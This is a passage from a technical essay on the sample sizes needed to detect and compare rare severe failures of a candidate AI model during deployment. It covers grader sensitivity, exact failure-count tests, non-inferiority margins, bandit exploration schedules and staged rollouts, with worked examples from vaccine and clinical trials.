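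Sensitivity can be much lower than 0.6. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an AI agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. In one batch of test conversations, the automated check caught two of the nine recurring problems that human reviewers confirmed. If it caught individual failures at the same rate, the running example would need about 135,000 exposures.

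In another batch of 100 conversations, people confirmed 23 defects and the automated check flagged none. If a check's sensitivity is zero, more traffic will not help it detect failures. The cause was partly organisational, because the language model that graded the conversations often described the problems in its notes, but the check that could block a release did not use the model's scores. That check covered only crashes, missing replies and a few fixed rules.

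The grader also missed some kinds of failure more often than others. It was better at noticing a reply in the wrong language than an error that depended on several earlier messages, such as an item that had wrongly appeared in the customer's order. A single value of s can obscure this difference. An operator might have a good chance of catching at least one failure but almost no chance of catching a particular kind.

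To measure s, people have to find real failures without relying on the grader, then check how many of them the grader caught. When failures occur once in 10,000 requests, there may be few to check. Developers can write examples, but the grader may catch those more easily than the failures that occur in use.

### False flags

A grader can also flag harmless outputs. Suppose its false-positive rate, f, is 1 in 1,000. With the candidate failing on 1 request in 10,000 and s at 0.6, the grader raises about seventeen false flags for every failure it catches. In 49,900 exposures, the operator should expect about 53 flags, of which three are real failures.

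The share of flags that are real is

sp / (sp + (1 − p)f),

which here is about 6%. Perfect sensitivity would raise it only to 9%. Reducing false positives to 1 in 100,000 would raise it to 86%.

The same arithmetic applies when doctors screen for rare diseases. Smith, Winkler and Fryback (2000), in *The First Positive*, describe a newborn, Casey, who tested positive for a genetic disorder that affects about 1 baby in 250,000. The test had previously given 13,000 negative results and no positives. If its false-positive rate were zero, Casey would certainly have the disorder. If the rate were at the rule-of-three limit, 3 in 13,000, the chance would be 1.7%. Using a prior based on discussions with the test's developers, Smith and colleagues estimated the chance at 5.3%. Follow-up tests showed that Casey did not have the disorder.

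The example also shows why an upper limit is not always the cautious choice. Assuming a high false-positive rate makes the test look worse, but it also makes a sick baby's positive result easier to dismiss. An operator who assumes a high rate for a grader could likewise dismiss a real failure.

Statisticians can correct an observed flag rate for known grader errors. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply a formula from 1978 to language models that grade other models. For failure rates, it becomes

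estimated p = (flag rate − f) / (s − f).

The correction works well for common errors but is hard to use for failures as rare as 1 in 10,000. In the example, the grader would flag about 1.06 of every 1,000 candidate outputs and 1.03 of every 1,000 incumbent outputs, although the candidate fails twice as often. Subtracting f leaves a very small remainder, so f has to be known precisely. Lee and colleagues include the uncertainty about s and f in their confidence intervals, and here it would account for most of their width. People would have to check about 2.5 million harmless outputs to reduce the standard error from f alone to a third of the candidate's failure rate.

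Reading the 53 flagged outputs takes far less work. This second check removes most false flags, but reviewers can also reject real failures. If they recognise 90% of the real failures they see, the combined sensitivity falls from 0.6 to 0.54, and the number of exposures needed rises to about 55,500.

### Many kinds of failure

A developer usually wants to detect several kinds of failure, such as encouraging self-harm or leaking private data. Suppose there are 20 such kinds, each occurring on 1 request in 10,000. With 29,956 exposures, each kind has a 5% chance of going unseen. If the kinds are independent, the chance of missing at least one is 64%.

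The *union bound* gives a simple correction. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never greater than the sum of their separate chances, whether or not they are independent. To keep the overall chance of a miss at 5%, the developer allows each of the 20 categories a 0.25% chance of being missed. The logarithm in the formula rises from 3.0 to 6.0, so the required sample doubles to about 59,900 exposures. The sample grows slowly as more categories are added, and a thousand would require only 3.3 times the original sample.

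Adding versions increases the number of possible misses in the same way. Five candidates with 20 categories each make 100 possible misses, which raises the logarithm to 7.6. Each candidate then needs about 76,000 exposures of its own, because traffic handled by one version provides no direct evidence about another.

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) proposes this kind of correction for software that reads financial documents. The software may process documents automatically only if the upper confidence limit on the rate of each type of error is within the maximum tolerated for that type. Williams and colleagues assume a maximum number of kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has yet named, then apply the union bound to them. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) addresses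 a related problem, developing confidence limits for the probability of the most probable category that has not yet appeared.

If an operator sees no failure of any kind in n exposures, the results need no correction for multiple categories. The rule of three bounds the combined failure rate at 3/n, and no single category can be more common than the total. The correction matters when an operator plans to detect every category above a certain rate, or when some categories have produced failures and others have not.

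### Whether a clean test shows safety

Suppose a candidate handles 100,000 requests without a failure and the grader is perfect. A version that failed on 1 request in 10,000 would pass this test about once in 22,000 attempts, so the result is very strong evidence against that rate. Kaur rightly objects to dismissing clean tests as worthless. 299 clean exposures are enough to meet the 95% standard for failures as common as 1 in 100.

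After 100,000 clean exposures, the zero-failure bound is still about 3 in 100,000. At that rate, the next billion requests would produce about 30,000 severe failures. This is an upper limit, not a forecast, and the true number might be zero. From the same data, the average prediction is about 10,000 failures with a uniform prior and about 5,000 with a Jeffreys prior.

A test can miss rare failures because a service handles far more requests after the test than during it. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) makes this point about tests before release, even when their queries come from the same distribution as real use. Angell and colleagues note that people query language models billions of times a day.

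If a test finds no failures, we can be 95% confident that the same number of later requests would produce at most about three failures on average. This limit grows in proportion to the number of later requests. To show with the same confidence that the next billion requests would produce at most 100 failures on average, an operator would need about 30 million test requests without a failure. A candidate that received 10,000 requests a day would take more than eight years to collect them.

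## How many requests it takes to tell two failure rates apart

About 30,000 requests give a 95% chance of seeing the candidate fail at least once, but they are far too few to show that it fails more often than the incumbent. If each version handles 30,000 requests, the incumbent will fail at least as many times as the candidate in about 32% of tests. A comparison needs many failures before the gap between the two counts is too large to be chance.

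### Deriving the sample size

Let pA be the incumbent's failure rate and pB the candidate's. Out of T requests, the candidate handles a share q and the incumbent handles the rest. Over n exposures, a version's observed failure rate varies around its true rate with a variance of p(1 − p)/n, or almost exactly p/n when failures are rare. The variances of two independent estimates add up, so the observed difference between the versions has a variance of

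[pA/(1 − q) + pB/q] / T.

The square root of this is the standard error. The test raises an alarm when the observed difference exceeds zα standard errors, where zα depends on the false-alarm risk that the operator accepts. To reach the desired power, the true difference must lie another zβ standard errors above that threshold. Setting pB − pA equal to zα + zβ standard errors and solving for T gives

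T = (zα + zβ)² × [pA/(1 − q) + pB/q] / (pB − pA)².

A one-sided test checks only for evidence that the candidate is worse. With a false-alarm risk of 5%, zα is 1.645, and with 80% power, zβ is 0.842. In the running example, an even split needs about 742,000 requests, or 371,000 per version. The candidate would average 37 failures and the incumbent 18.5, about 56 in total. The test raises an alarm if the candidate has at least about 12 more failures than the incumbent, and the expected gap is 18.5.

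The candidate therefore needs about twelve times as many exposures for this comparison as it does to show a first failure. A stricter test, with a 1% false-alarm risk and 90% power, would take about 781,000 exposures per version. These figures assume that the operator checks the results only once, at the planned end, because repeated checks raise the false-alarm risk.

The operator doesn't know pA and pB in advance, so she must choose the smallest difference worth detecting. That choice matters more than any other because the formula squares the difference. The table assumes an even split and an incumbent that fails on 1 request in 20,000.

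| Candidate's failure rate | Expected failures, both versions | Exposures per version |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times the incumbent's | 25 | 124,000 |
| 2 times | 56 | 371,000 |
| 1.5 times | 155 | 1.24 million |
| 1.2 times | 748 | 6.8 million |

On a service with a million requests a day, the increase in the last row would cause ten extra severe failures daily.

### Why a small share costs time

Few operators would send half their traffic to a version whose safety they are still checking, so the next table applies the formula to smaller shares in the running example.

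| Candidate's share | Total requests | Candidate exposures | Days at a million requests a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 742,000 | 371,000 | 0.7 |
| 10% | 2.6 million | 261,000 | 2.6 |
| 5% | 5.1 million | 254,000 | 5.1 |
| 1% | 24.9 million | 249,000 | 24.9 |

At a 1% share, the test takes more than thirty times as long as at an even split, yet the candidate handles a third fewer requests. When the incumbent handles nearly everything, its failure rate is soon known almost exactly, and only the candidate's remains uncertain. The number of candidate exposures then approaches a floor of

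(zα + zβ)² × pB / (pB − pA)²,

which is about 247,000 here. The candidate has to collect nearly that many however small its share, so halving a small share roughly doubles the wait.

Sending the candidate a small share of requests protects users. The candidate would cause about 25 failures during the test instead of 37, and they would occur slowly enough for someone to intervene. But the operator may keep the share small and end the test too early. After one week at 1%, the candidate would have handled 70,000 requests, and the test would have only about 40% power.

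The share that minimises total traffic follows from the same formula. Setting the derivative of pA/(1 − q) + pB/q to zero gives

q/(1 − q) = √(pB/pA).

Sending more traffic to the version that fails more often can reduce the total needed, because that version's observed rate is noisier. In the example, the best split sends 58.6% of traffic to the candidate and reduces the total from 742,000 requests to 721,000. This 3% saving hardly justifies sending most users to the less safe version. Chandereng, Wei and Chappell (2018) derive the same square-root rule for medicine in *Imbalanced Randomization in Clinical Trials* and call the gain over an even split usually trivial in comparisons of this kind.

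A split far from the best one can noticeably increase the sample size needed. Chandereng and colleagues discuss a trial of a procedure for opening blocked heart arteries. The trial assigned three patients to hospitals without on-site heart surgery for every one assigned to a hospital with it. The investigators chose that ratio to give surgeons enough training. It required about 21% more patients than the best ratio, while an even split would have required 1% more. Some bandit algorithms try to find the best split as results arrive.

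### A test that counts only failures

The formula relies on a normal approximation, which works poorly when failures are few. An exact alternative uses the total number of failures, n, and how they divide between the two versions.

If the versions have equal failure rates, each failure comes from the candidate with probability q, its share of the traffic. Given n failures in all, the candidate's count therefore follows a binomial distribution with n trials and probability q. If the rates differ, the probability becomes

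q × pB / [q × pB + (1 − q) × pA].

If requests are split evenly and the candidate fails twice as often as the other version, an expected two thirds of the failures come from the candidate. The *p-value* is the probability that, if the failure rates were equal, the candidate would have at least as many of the n failures as it did. The test raises an alarm when the p-value is below the chosen false-alarm risk.

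Microsoft has used this test on Azure, its cloud service, to check whether software changes make machines fail more often. Pandey, Dang and colleagues (2020), in *Breaking hypothesis testing for failure rates*, derive it by assuming that failures are independent and arrive at a constant average rate. The calculation doesn't depend on the unknown failure rate shared by both groups, so the test works the same way for common and rare failures. Under those assumptions, no other one-sided test with the same false-alarm risk has more power.

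Suppose requests are split evenly between the two versions and 56 failures occur. The exact test raises an alarm if the candidate produced 35 or more of them. This happens about 4% of the time if both versions fail at the same rate, and about 79% of the time if the candidate fails twice as often as the other version. In the earlier example, where the candidate received 1% of requests for one day and had one of the 51 failures, the p-value is 0.40.

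This calculation depends on the number of requests only through the candidate's share of them. With an even split, ten failures against four give a p-value of 0.09, whether each version handled 50,000 requests or 50 million. More requests help because they produce more failures. Similarly, *From Test Performance to Risk-Based Effect Sizes* (2026), a paper on designing studies to validate medical tests, attributes the precision of a comparison to the number of events and the balance between the groups.

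When requests are split evenly between the two versions, fewer than five total failures cannot raise an alarm at the 5% level. If there were four failures and the candidate caused all of them, the p-value would still be one sixteenth, or 6.25%. An operator can check whether there are enough failures before looking at which version caused them.

### Where the normal approximation breaks down

Suppose the candidate fails three times in an evenly split test and the incumbent never does. A test based on the normal approximation, with the standard error estimated from these counts, finds a difference of 1.73 standard errors and raises an alarm. But the exact p-value is one eighth, the probability that three tosses of a fair coin all land heads.

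The opposite mistake can happen when the candidate gets a small share of requests. Suppose it has no failures in 10,000 exposures and the incumbent has 50 in 990,000. A version identical to the incumbent would have no failures in 10,000 exposures about 60% of the time, so this result is only weak evidence that the candidate is safer. The normal approximation makes the evidence look overwhelming, putting the candidate about seven standard errors below the incumbent. It estimates uncertainty from the observed rate, so it assigns none to the rate of a version with no observed failures.

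*From Test Performance to Risk-Based Effect Sizes* recommends a minimum of five to ten expected events for each quantity the statistical model estimates. This is a sensible check on a plan, but it doesn't guarantee adequate power. Ten failures in total would be far too few to reliably detect a doubling of the failure rate.

The sample-size formula is also inexact when the split is uneven. In the running example, the exact test reaches 80% power with roughly 4 million requests at a 5% share and 19 million at a 1% share, about a fifth fewer than the formula gives. The formula's alarm threshold is based on how much the candidate's failure count would vary at the higher failure rate. The count varies less if the candidate is no worse than the incumbent, so the exact test can use a lower threshold with the same false-alarm risk. With an even split, the exact test needs slightly more requests than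 the formula gives, because failures come in whole numbers, which keeps the test's false-alarm risk below the allowed 5%.

Neither method corrects for failures that occur together, such as several in one conversation. On Azure, one machine hosts several customers' virtual machines, so a crash interrupts all of them. If every failure in an evenly split test came as a pair, a nominal 5% false-alarm risk would actually be about 12%, and the operator would need twice as many failures to get the same information. Pandey and colleagues still favour the test for such data, but they adjust the nominal false-alarm setting to match the real rate of false alarms and treat the waiting time calculated for independent failures as a minimum.

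### No significant difference and no worse than a margin

A developer who needed only a non-significant result could get one by running a short test. With 10,000 requests per version in the running example, the expected total is 1.5 failures, so the test would almost never find a significant difference.

A *non-inferiority* test reverses the burden of proof. The operator first sets a margin, Δ, the largest increase in the failure rate that she would accept. The test begins by assuming that the candidate is worse than the incumbent by at least Δ, and it approves the candidate only if the data make that assumption implausible. A small sample then counts against the candidate. The required traffic is

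T = (zα + zβ)² × [pA/(1 − q) + pB/q] / [Δ − (pB − pA)]².

Suppose both versions have a true failure rate of 1 in 20,000 requests, and the margin is also 1 in 20,000. With an even split, a 5% risk of wrongly approving a candidate at the margin, and 80% power, the test needs about 247,000 requests per version.

That margin of 1 in 20,000 would allow 50 extra severe failures a day on a service with a million daily requests. Reducing it to 1 in 200,000, or five extra failures a day, raises the requirement a hundredfold, to about 25 million exposures per version. The margin can also be a ratio. Showing that the candidate's rate is less than twice the incumbent's, when the two are equal, takes about 515,000 exposures per version. This is more than the fixed margin of 1 in 20,000 requires because the limit then depends on the incumbent's rate, which is uncertain.

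A candidate that is slightly worse than the incumbent, but still within the margin, is much harder to approve. If its true rate is 1.5 times the incumbent's, the fixed margin of 1 in 20,000 requires about 1.24 million exposures per version, five times as many as for a candidate as safe as the incumbent. *Sample size for comparing negative binomial rates in noninferiority and equivalence trials* (2017) shows the same effect in clinical trials with clustered events. In one example, the trial must show that the new treatment's event rate is less than 1.2 times the standard treatment's. It needs 176 patients if the true ratio is 0.65, but 1,789 if the two rates are equal.

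*Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (2024) simulates tests of *guardrail metrics*, measures that a new version must not worsen by more than a set margin. The tests were designed for 80% power. When the new version was worse by exactly the margin, a test for deterioration detected the problem 73% of the time. A company that adopted every version without a significant deterioration would have adopted the bad version the other 27% of the time. The non-inferiority test wrongly approved it 5% of the time.

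The two tests can also both give a positive result. In simulations designed for 95% power, where both versions had the same true failure rate, the new version tested as significantly worse and also within the margin in about 2% of experiments. These results are compatible because a difference can be distinguishable from zero and still be small enough to accept.

The heart trial tested whether hospitals without on-site surgery raised the six-week death rate by less than a non-inferiority margin of 0.4 percentage points. Among 18,867 patients, 0.9% died at those hospitals and 1.0% at the others. The 95% interval for the difference ran from −0.31 to 0.23 percentage points, so its upper end was below the margin and the trial showed non-inferiority.

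### The first rotavirus vaccine and its successor

In August 1998, US regulators licensed RotaShield, the first vaccine against rotavirus, a common cause of severe diarrhoea in small children. The manufacturer withdrew it fourteen months later because it caused *intussusception*, a bowel obstruction in which one part of the intestine folds into another.

CDC's *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine*, a July 1999 report from the US public health agency, gives five such cases among 10,054 vaccinated infants and one among 4,633 controls in trials before licensing. The observed rate was 2.3 times as high in the vaccinated group, but the difference was not statistically significant.

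Vaccinated infants made up 68.5% of the total, so if the vaccine had no effect, each case had a 68.5% chance of being in that group. Under that assumption, the exact test gives a probability of 0.39 that five or more of the six cases would be in vaccinated infants. Even if all six had been, the p-value would have been 0.10, so no split of six cases could have produced an alarm at the 5% level. The review *Rotavirus vaccination and intussusception* notes that investigators had not designed these trials to assess this risk.

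The counts are also a poor measure of RotaShield itself. According to a later CDC account, *Rotavirus Vaccine (RotaShield®) and Intussusception*, they come from 27 trials of several candidate vaccines, and only about 7,000 infants received RotaShield in studies before licensing. All five cases among vaccinated infants followed a second or third dose, whereas later investigations found the greatest risk after the first. The five cases may therefore have had little to do with the effect found later.

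Although the result was not significant, the package insert listed intussusception as a possible side effect, and health officials encouraged doctors to report cases. By July 1999 they had received 15 reports. Among patients of one Californian health provider, the risk of intussusception in the week after vaccination was 5.7 times the normal risk, with a 95% interval from 0.7 to 50. This increase was not significant either, but the CDC recommended postponing vaccination because three sources of data all suggested a higher risk. It later estimated that RotaShield caused one or two extra cases per 10,000 vaccinated infants.

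Finding this by simply comparing two groups would have required a very large trial. The planners of the next vaccine's trial assumed a background rate equivalent to about 1.4 cases per 10,000 infants over the 102 days of interest. At that rate, the two-rate formula requires about 235,000 infants per group to detect one extra case per 10,000, and about 74,000 per group to detect two.

*Evaluating the safety of a rotavirus vaccine* (Heyse, Kuter and colleagues, 2008) describes the two rules used in the trial of the successor, Merck's RotaTeq. At the end of the trial, the 95% upper confidence limit on the ratio of the vaccine group's risk to the placebo group's had to be 10 or less. The planners expected about eight cases among the first 60,000 infants. With eight cases, the vaccine could pass only if at most four were in the vaccinated group. During the trial, an independent board compared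 the two groups after every confirmed case and could stop the trial if vaccinated infants had significantly more cases. Both rules used the exact binomial calculation.

A limit of 10 is loose, because at the assumed background rate a tenfold risk would mean about 13 extra cases per 10,000 infants, several times RotaShield's estimated excess. So most of the protection against another vaccine like RotaShield came from the rule for stopping early, which included a separate check on the week after each dose. Heyse and colleagues simulated a vaccine with RotaShield's known pattern of risk and found at least an 85% chance that the trial would stop.

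Results from the first 60,000 infants did not meet the final criterion, so the investigators enrolled about 10,000 more. A conventional trial of fixed size would have needed about 85,000 infants. *Safety and efficacy of a pentavalent human-bovine (WC3) reassortant rotavirus vaccine* (2006) reports six cases among 34,035 vaccinated infants and five among 34,003 who received placebo within 42 days of any dose. After adjustment for the staged design, the risk ratio was 1.6, with a 95% interval from 0.4 to 6.4. RotaTeq met the criterion, but the interval still included a substantial increase in risk.

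RotaTeq did turn out to increase the risk, by a smaller amount. *Intussusception Risk After Rotavirus Vaccination in U.S. Infants* (Yih, Lieu and colleagues, 2013) studied about 508,000 first doses and estimated 1.1 to 1.5 extra cases per 100,000 infants given a first dose, roughly a tenth of RotaShield's excess. Its main estimate for the first week, spread over 42 days, corresponds to a risk ratio of about 2.3, well inside the trial's interval. The trial had correctly shown that the risk was below its margin, but its similar case counts did not prove that there was no added risk.

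*Association Between Rotavirus Vaccination and Risk of Intussusception Among Neonates and Infants* pools trials of several rotavirus vaccines, with 200,594 infants and 108 cases, and also finds no significant association. By the two-rate formula, detecting an excess as small as RotaTeq's over the 102-day period would take around ten million infants per group. Yih and colleagues detected the excess with far fewer infants because their main analysis compared the days just after vaccination with later weeks in the same children. This excluded most of the background cases, which would otherwise have hidden the small number caused by the vaccine.

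## How an exploration schedule turns traffic into evidence

Seeing the candidate's first failure takes about 30,000 candidate exposures, and comparing its failure rate with the incumbent's takes about 250,000 or more. An operator, however, sets shares of traffic, and the number of exposures follows from those shares. If q_t is the candidate's share when request t arrives, the expected number of candidate exposures after T requests is

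n(T) = q_1 + q_2 + … + q_T.

When the operator fixes the schedule in advance, only this total, n(T), affects the chance of seeing a failure. The probability of no candidate failure in T requests is the product of the terms (1 − q_t × p), which for small p is almost exactly e^(−p × n(T)). If the mix of traffic stays the same, 30,000 exposures give the same 95% chance of seeing a failure whether they are spread over a year or an hour.

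The calculations below assume that the incumbent keeps the better average score, so the candidate receives only exploration traffic. A candidate that overtook the incumbent would collect exposures much faster, but most users would then already be using it.

### Exposures under each schedule

A candidate that gets a fixed share q of the traffic receives qT exposures. A constant exploration rate also fixes the candidate's share while another version is preferred. *Algorithms for multi-armed bandit problems* (2014) describes the epsilon-greedy rule, which gives each version that is not currently preferred ε/k of the traffic, where ε is the exploration rate and k is the number of versions. With two versions and an exploration rate of 10%, the candidate gets 5% of the traffic while it is not preferred.

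Most other schedules come from research on *regret*, the total average reward lost by not always using the version with the best average. Reward is a score between 0 and 1, where higher is better. A constant exploration rate makes regret grow in proportion to T, because the rule keeps sending a fixed share of requests to the worse version. Researchers therefore look for schedules that explore less over time.

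Explore-then-commit gives each version N exposures at the start, and the candidate's total then stops at N. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) chooses N by balancing two costs. With two versions, exploration costs at most N, since N requests go to the worse version and each loses at most 1. Afterwards, each request can lose about √(log T / N), the likely error in the measured averages, so the remaining requests lose up to about T × √(log T / N). The two costs are equal when

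N = T^(2/3) × (log T)^(1/3).

For a month's traffic at a million requests a day (30 million in total), the formula gives each version about 250,000 exposures. That is plenty to see a failure for the first time, and collecting them would take half a day at an even split. But half the users get the worse version during that time, and *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* calls the performance of this phase "terrible".

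Spreading the exploration out avoids this. If the exploration rate falls as t^(−1/3), about 1.5 × T^(2/3) of the first T requests are exploratory on average, and the candidate gets half of them. After a million requests, its share of new traffic has dropped to 0.5%.

Some forced-exploration rules give the candidate about √T exposures in total. The last schedule lowers the exploration rate as c/t, where c is a constant. The rate cannot exceed 100%, so the first c requests are all exploration, and the candidate's total is

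(c/2) × [1 + ln(T/c)].

According to *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012), this kind of schedule keeps regret to the order of log T if c is large enough.

The table shows how much traffic each schedule needs to give the candidate 29,956 exposures, enough for a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs on 1 request in 10,000.

| Schedule | Candidate exposures after T requests | Requests needed | Time at a million a day |
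|---|---|---|---|
| Explore-then-commit, even split | T/2, up to N | 60,000, if N is at least 29,956 | 1.4 hours |
| Fixed share, 5% | 0.05T | 600,000 | 14 hours |
| Fixed share, 1% | 0.01T | 3 million | 3 days |
| Rate t^(−1/3) | 0.75 × T^(2/3) | 8 million | 8 days |
| Forced exposures totalling √T | √T | 900 million | 2.5 years |
| Rate c/t, c = 1,000 | 500 × [1 + ln(T/1,000)] | 4 × 10^28 | 10^20 years |

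Rarer failures widen the gap between schedules. Detecting a failure that occurs on 1 request in 100,000, rather than 1 in 10,000, takes 10 times as much traffic with a fixed share, 32 times as much with the t^(−1/3) schedule and 100 times as much with the √T schedule. The √T schedule then needs nearly 250 years of requests.

Some of these figures depend heavily on constants. The t^(−1/3) rule in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* also multiplies the rate by a slowly growing factor, about 3 after a million requests, which would cut the 8 million to under 2 million. The c/t schedule is far more sensitive:

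| c | Requests needed for 29,956 candidate exposures |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4 × 10^28 |
| 5,000 | 290 million |
| 10,000 | 1.5 million |
| 20,000 | 147,000 |

In the theory, c depends on the gap between the versions' average rewards. With two versions, c is 2/d², where d must be smaller than the gap. A c of 1,000 is enough if the averages differ by more than about 0.045. If they differ by only 0.01, c has to exceed 20,000, and the candidate gets its 30,000 exposures almost at once. The amount of evidence about severe failures therefore depends on how close the versions' average rewards are, which need not be related to how often either version fails severely.

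Schedules designed to limit lost average reward can thus give far too few exposures to detect rare failures. This does no harm if the operator rejects the candidate and never uses it, but it matters if the operator later adopts the candidate for another reason, such as a lower running cost, and someone takes months of trial without a severe failure as a sign of safety. With c at 1,000, a year of trial at a million requests a day gives the candidate about 6,900 exposures, and it would have an even chance of showing no failure.

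### What the forced-exploration algorithm guarantees

How much forced exploration helps depends on the thresholds for how long a version can wait between requests. The algorithm of Qi and colleagues sends each request to the version with the best average unless another version's wait has reached the threshold. It then sends the request to the version that has waited longest. The algorithm runs in rounds, and each round has its own threshold, which may rise from one round to the next but never fall. A round ends once every version has handled at least one request in it.

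While the incumbent is ahead, each round contains one forced request to the candidate and lasts for about as many requests as the threshold. A constant threshold of √T therefore fits about √T rounds into T requests. If the threshold is 1 in the first round, 2 in the second and so on, about √(2T) rounds fit. Qi and colleagues also test thresholds that grow exponentially, as e^(r/log T) in round r. For a service with a million requests a day, planned over a year, the candidate receives:

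| Threshold | Forced exposures in a year | Chance of at least one failure at 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Constant, √T | 19,100 | 85% |
| Rising by one each round | 27,000 | 93% |
| Exponential | 330 | 3% |

Qi and colleagues single out the exponential thresholds for their performance in simulations, measured by regret. Those simulations lasted 100,000 requests, so even the constant threshold would have forced only about 316 requests to each version.

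Their guarantee is an upper limit on how often the algorithm uses a version with a worse average reward. Let H(t) be the number of forced requests that this version has received by request t, g the gap between the two averages, and σ a measure of how widely rewards vary. With M = 8σ²/g², the expected number of requests to the worse version is at most

H(T) + 2M × e^(1/M) × [e^(−H(1)/M) + … + e^(−H(T)/M)].

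The first term counts the forced requests. The rest covers requests that the algorithm sends to the worse version by mistake. A mistake requires the worse version's measured average to be too high, or the better version's to be too low, by at least half the gap, and this becomes exponentially less likely as forced requests accumulate. The algorithm's main attraction is that it does not require the value of σ, but the proof assumes that very large deviations in reward are about as rare as in a normal distribution.

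This sets a maximum on exposures to the version with the worse average, but detection needs a minimum. The algorithm guarantees a minimum through the forced count H(T), but the regret bound is lower when H(T) is low. Qi and colleagues warn against thresholds that stay below a fixed constant because regret then grows in proportion to T, yet those are the thresholds that keep supplying exposures at a steady rate.

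The guarantee is still uninformative even if the reward depends only on severe failures. If a request scores 0 when it ends in a severe failure and 1 otherwise, the gap between the candidate and the incumbent is 0.00005. With σ at 1/2, the standard value for scores between 0 and 1, M is 800 million. For the √T threshold, the limit on requests to the worse version is then larger than T until T reaches about 10^36, so it places no constraint on any real service.

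By the same arithmetic, a guarantee that regret stays below √T offers little protection against rare failures. A rule that always used the candidate would lose 50 units of reward in a million requests, well under the limit of 1,000. It would stay under the limit until 400 million requests, and by then it would have caused 20,000 additional severe failures compared with always using the incumbent.

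Qi and colleagues also describe a variant for services whose rewards change over time. It returns to the first threshold at regular intervals, so forced exploration doesn't keep getting rarer. With thresholds that rise by one each round and restart after every million requests, the candidate would get about 1,400 exposures a day and reach 30,000 in three weeks. Because the variant averages only recent results, an operator using it to look for severe failures would have to keep a separate count for the whole trial.

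"Forced exploration" can also mean an opening phase in which each option gets a set number of trials before a bandit rule takes over. *Regression Oracles and Exploration Strategies for Short-Horizon Multi-Armed Bandits* (Gray, Zhu and Ontañón, 2021) uses four trials per option in simulations of a game that encourages people to walk more. Readers can therefore infer little from the term alone about how many exposures a version will receive.

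### A staged rollout, stage by stage

In a staged rollout, the candidate's total exposures are its share of traffic in each stage multiplied by the requests in that stage, summed over all stages. For example, if a service with a million requests a day gives the candidate 1% of them for three days, 5% for the next three and 25% for three more, and no failures occur, the candidate has handled 930,000 requests without a failure.

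| End of stage | Total candidate exposures | Zero-failure bound | Chance of a clean run at 1 in 10,000 | Chance of a clean run at 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 5% | 74% |
| 5% | 180,000 | 1 in 60,000 | under 1 in 10 million | 17% |
| 25% | 930,000 | 1 in 310,000 | practically zero | 0.01% |

The last stage provides four fifths of the exposures. A failure that occurs once in 100,000 requests will probably not appear until the second stage, when five times as many users are exposed.

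An operator can also use the bound to estimate how many failures the next stage could cause. If the true rate is no higher than the bound, a stage of m exposures that follows n exposures without a failure will produce at most about 3m/n failures on average. Here that is 15 failures in the second stage, 12.5 in the third and about 3 a day after full release. An operator who finds 15 too many can lengthen the first stage or shrink the second.

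*Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (Zhao, Liu and Deb, 2019) describes the system Uber built for changes to its apps. Its example template gives a new feature to 1%, 5%, 20%, 50% and finally 100% of users, moving up one stage a day. At a million requests a day, the decision to move from 1% to 5% would be based on 10,000 exposures, and there would be a 37% chance that a failure with a rate of 1 in 10,000 had not yet occurred.

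Three kinds of schedule differ in how they determine when to enlarge the new version's share of traffic. A time-based schedule enlarges the share after a set period unless an alarm goes off. A power-based schedule is designed to collect a sample large enough to detect a stated difference. A risk-based schedule enlarges the share as fast as possible while keeping the probability of exceeding a stated loss below a limit.

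Their own tests looked for common problems. They measured an outcome that about 70% of sessions achieve, and the system had to be able to detect a 5% change in it before full release. The trials that reached full release used between 9,300 and 13,400 observations on average. Even if every observation had come from the new feature, a failure with a rate of 1 in 10,000 would have had at least a 26% chance of going unseen. A power-based schedule can work for severe failures too, but the operator has to base the sample size on the failure rate she wants to detect, not on an everyday measure.

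Risk-based schedules need more care when failures are rare. *Balancing Risk and Reward* (Li, Mao and Bojinov, 2023) lets the operator set a budget for the total harm a rollout may do and a small acceptable probability of exceeding it. After each stage, the algorithm calculates the largest next stage that stays within both limits. The main version assumes that outcomes follow a normal distribution and estimates their spread from the data. If the outcome records only severe failures and none has occurred, the estimated spread is zero, so the estimated risk is also zero and the algorithm raises the new version's share of traffic to its maximum of 50%. An operator tracking rare failures would need the paper's extension for other kinds of outcome or a simpler rule such as 3m/n.

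Changing each version's share of traffic can also distort a comparison. Suppose both versions fail on 1 request in 20,000 during the first six days, then on 1 in 10,000 during the last three because riskier requests arrive. The candidate handles 81% of its requests in those last three days, compared with 28% for the incumbent. Over all nine days, the candidate's failure rate is about 1 in 11,000 and the incumbent's is about 1 in 15,600, so the candidate looks 41% worse even though the two versions are equally safe.

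This is an example of *Simpson's paradox*, in which combining groups creates or reverses a difference. Uber's template avoids it by comparing the new feature with a control group of the same size at each stage up to 50%, and ignoring data from everyone else. When failures are rare, that discards useful information about the incumbent. Comparing the versions within each stage and then combining the results also avoids the paradox, and it uses all the data.

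### What detection costs in failures

Under any schedule, a failure must occur on live traffic before it can be detected there. A perfect grader catches the first failure. A grader with a sensitivity of 0.6 misses some, so on average 1.7 failures occur by the time it catches one. An operator who completes all 29,956 planned exposures, even after detecting a failure, should expect three failures from the candidate.

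The larger the candidate's share of traffic, the sooner its first failure tends to come. At a million requests a day, the first failure takes a day on average with a 1% share, about five hours with 5% and about half an hour with 50%.

A larger share also raises the cost of any delay between a failure and the operator learning of it. A coding agent's user may notice deleted files at once, but a chatbot's harmful advice may come to light only when somebody complains. If the delay is D days and the service handles R requests a day, the number of failures by the time the operator learns of the first is on average

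1 + p × q × R × D.

With a two-day delay, the candidate causes about 3 failures at a 1% share of traffic, 11 at 5% and 101 at 50%. The incumbent would have caused about half as many on the same requests, so the net harm is about half of each figure.

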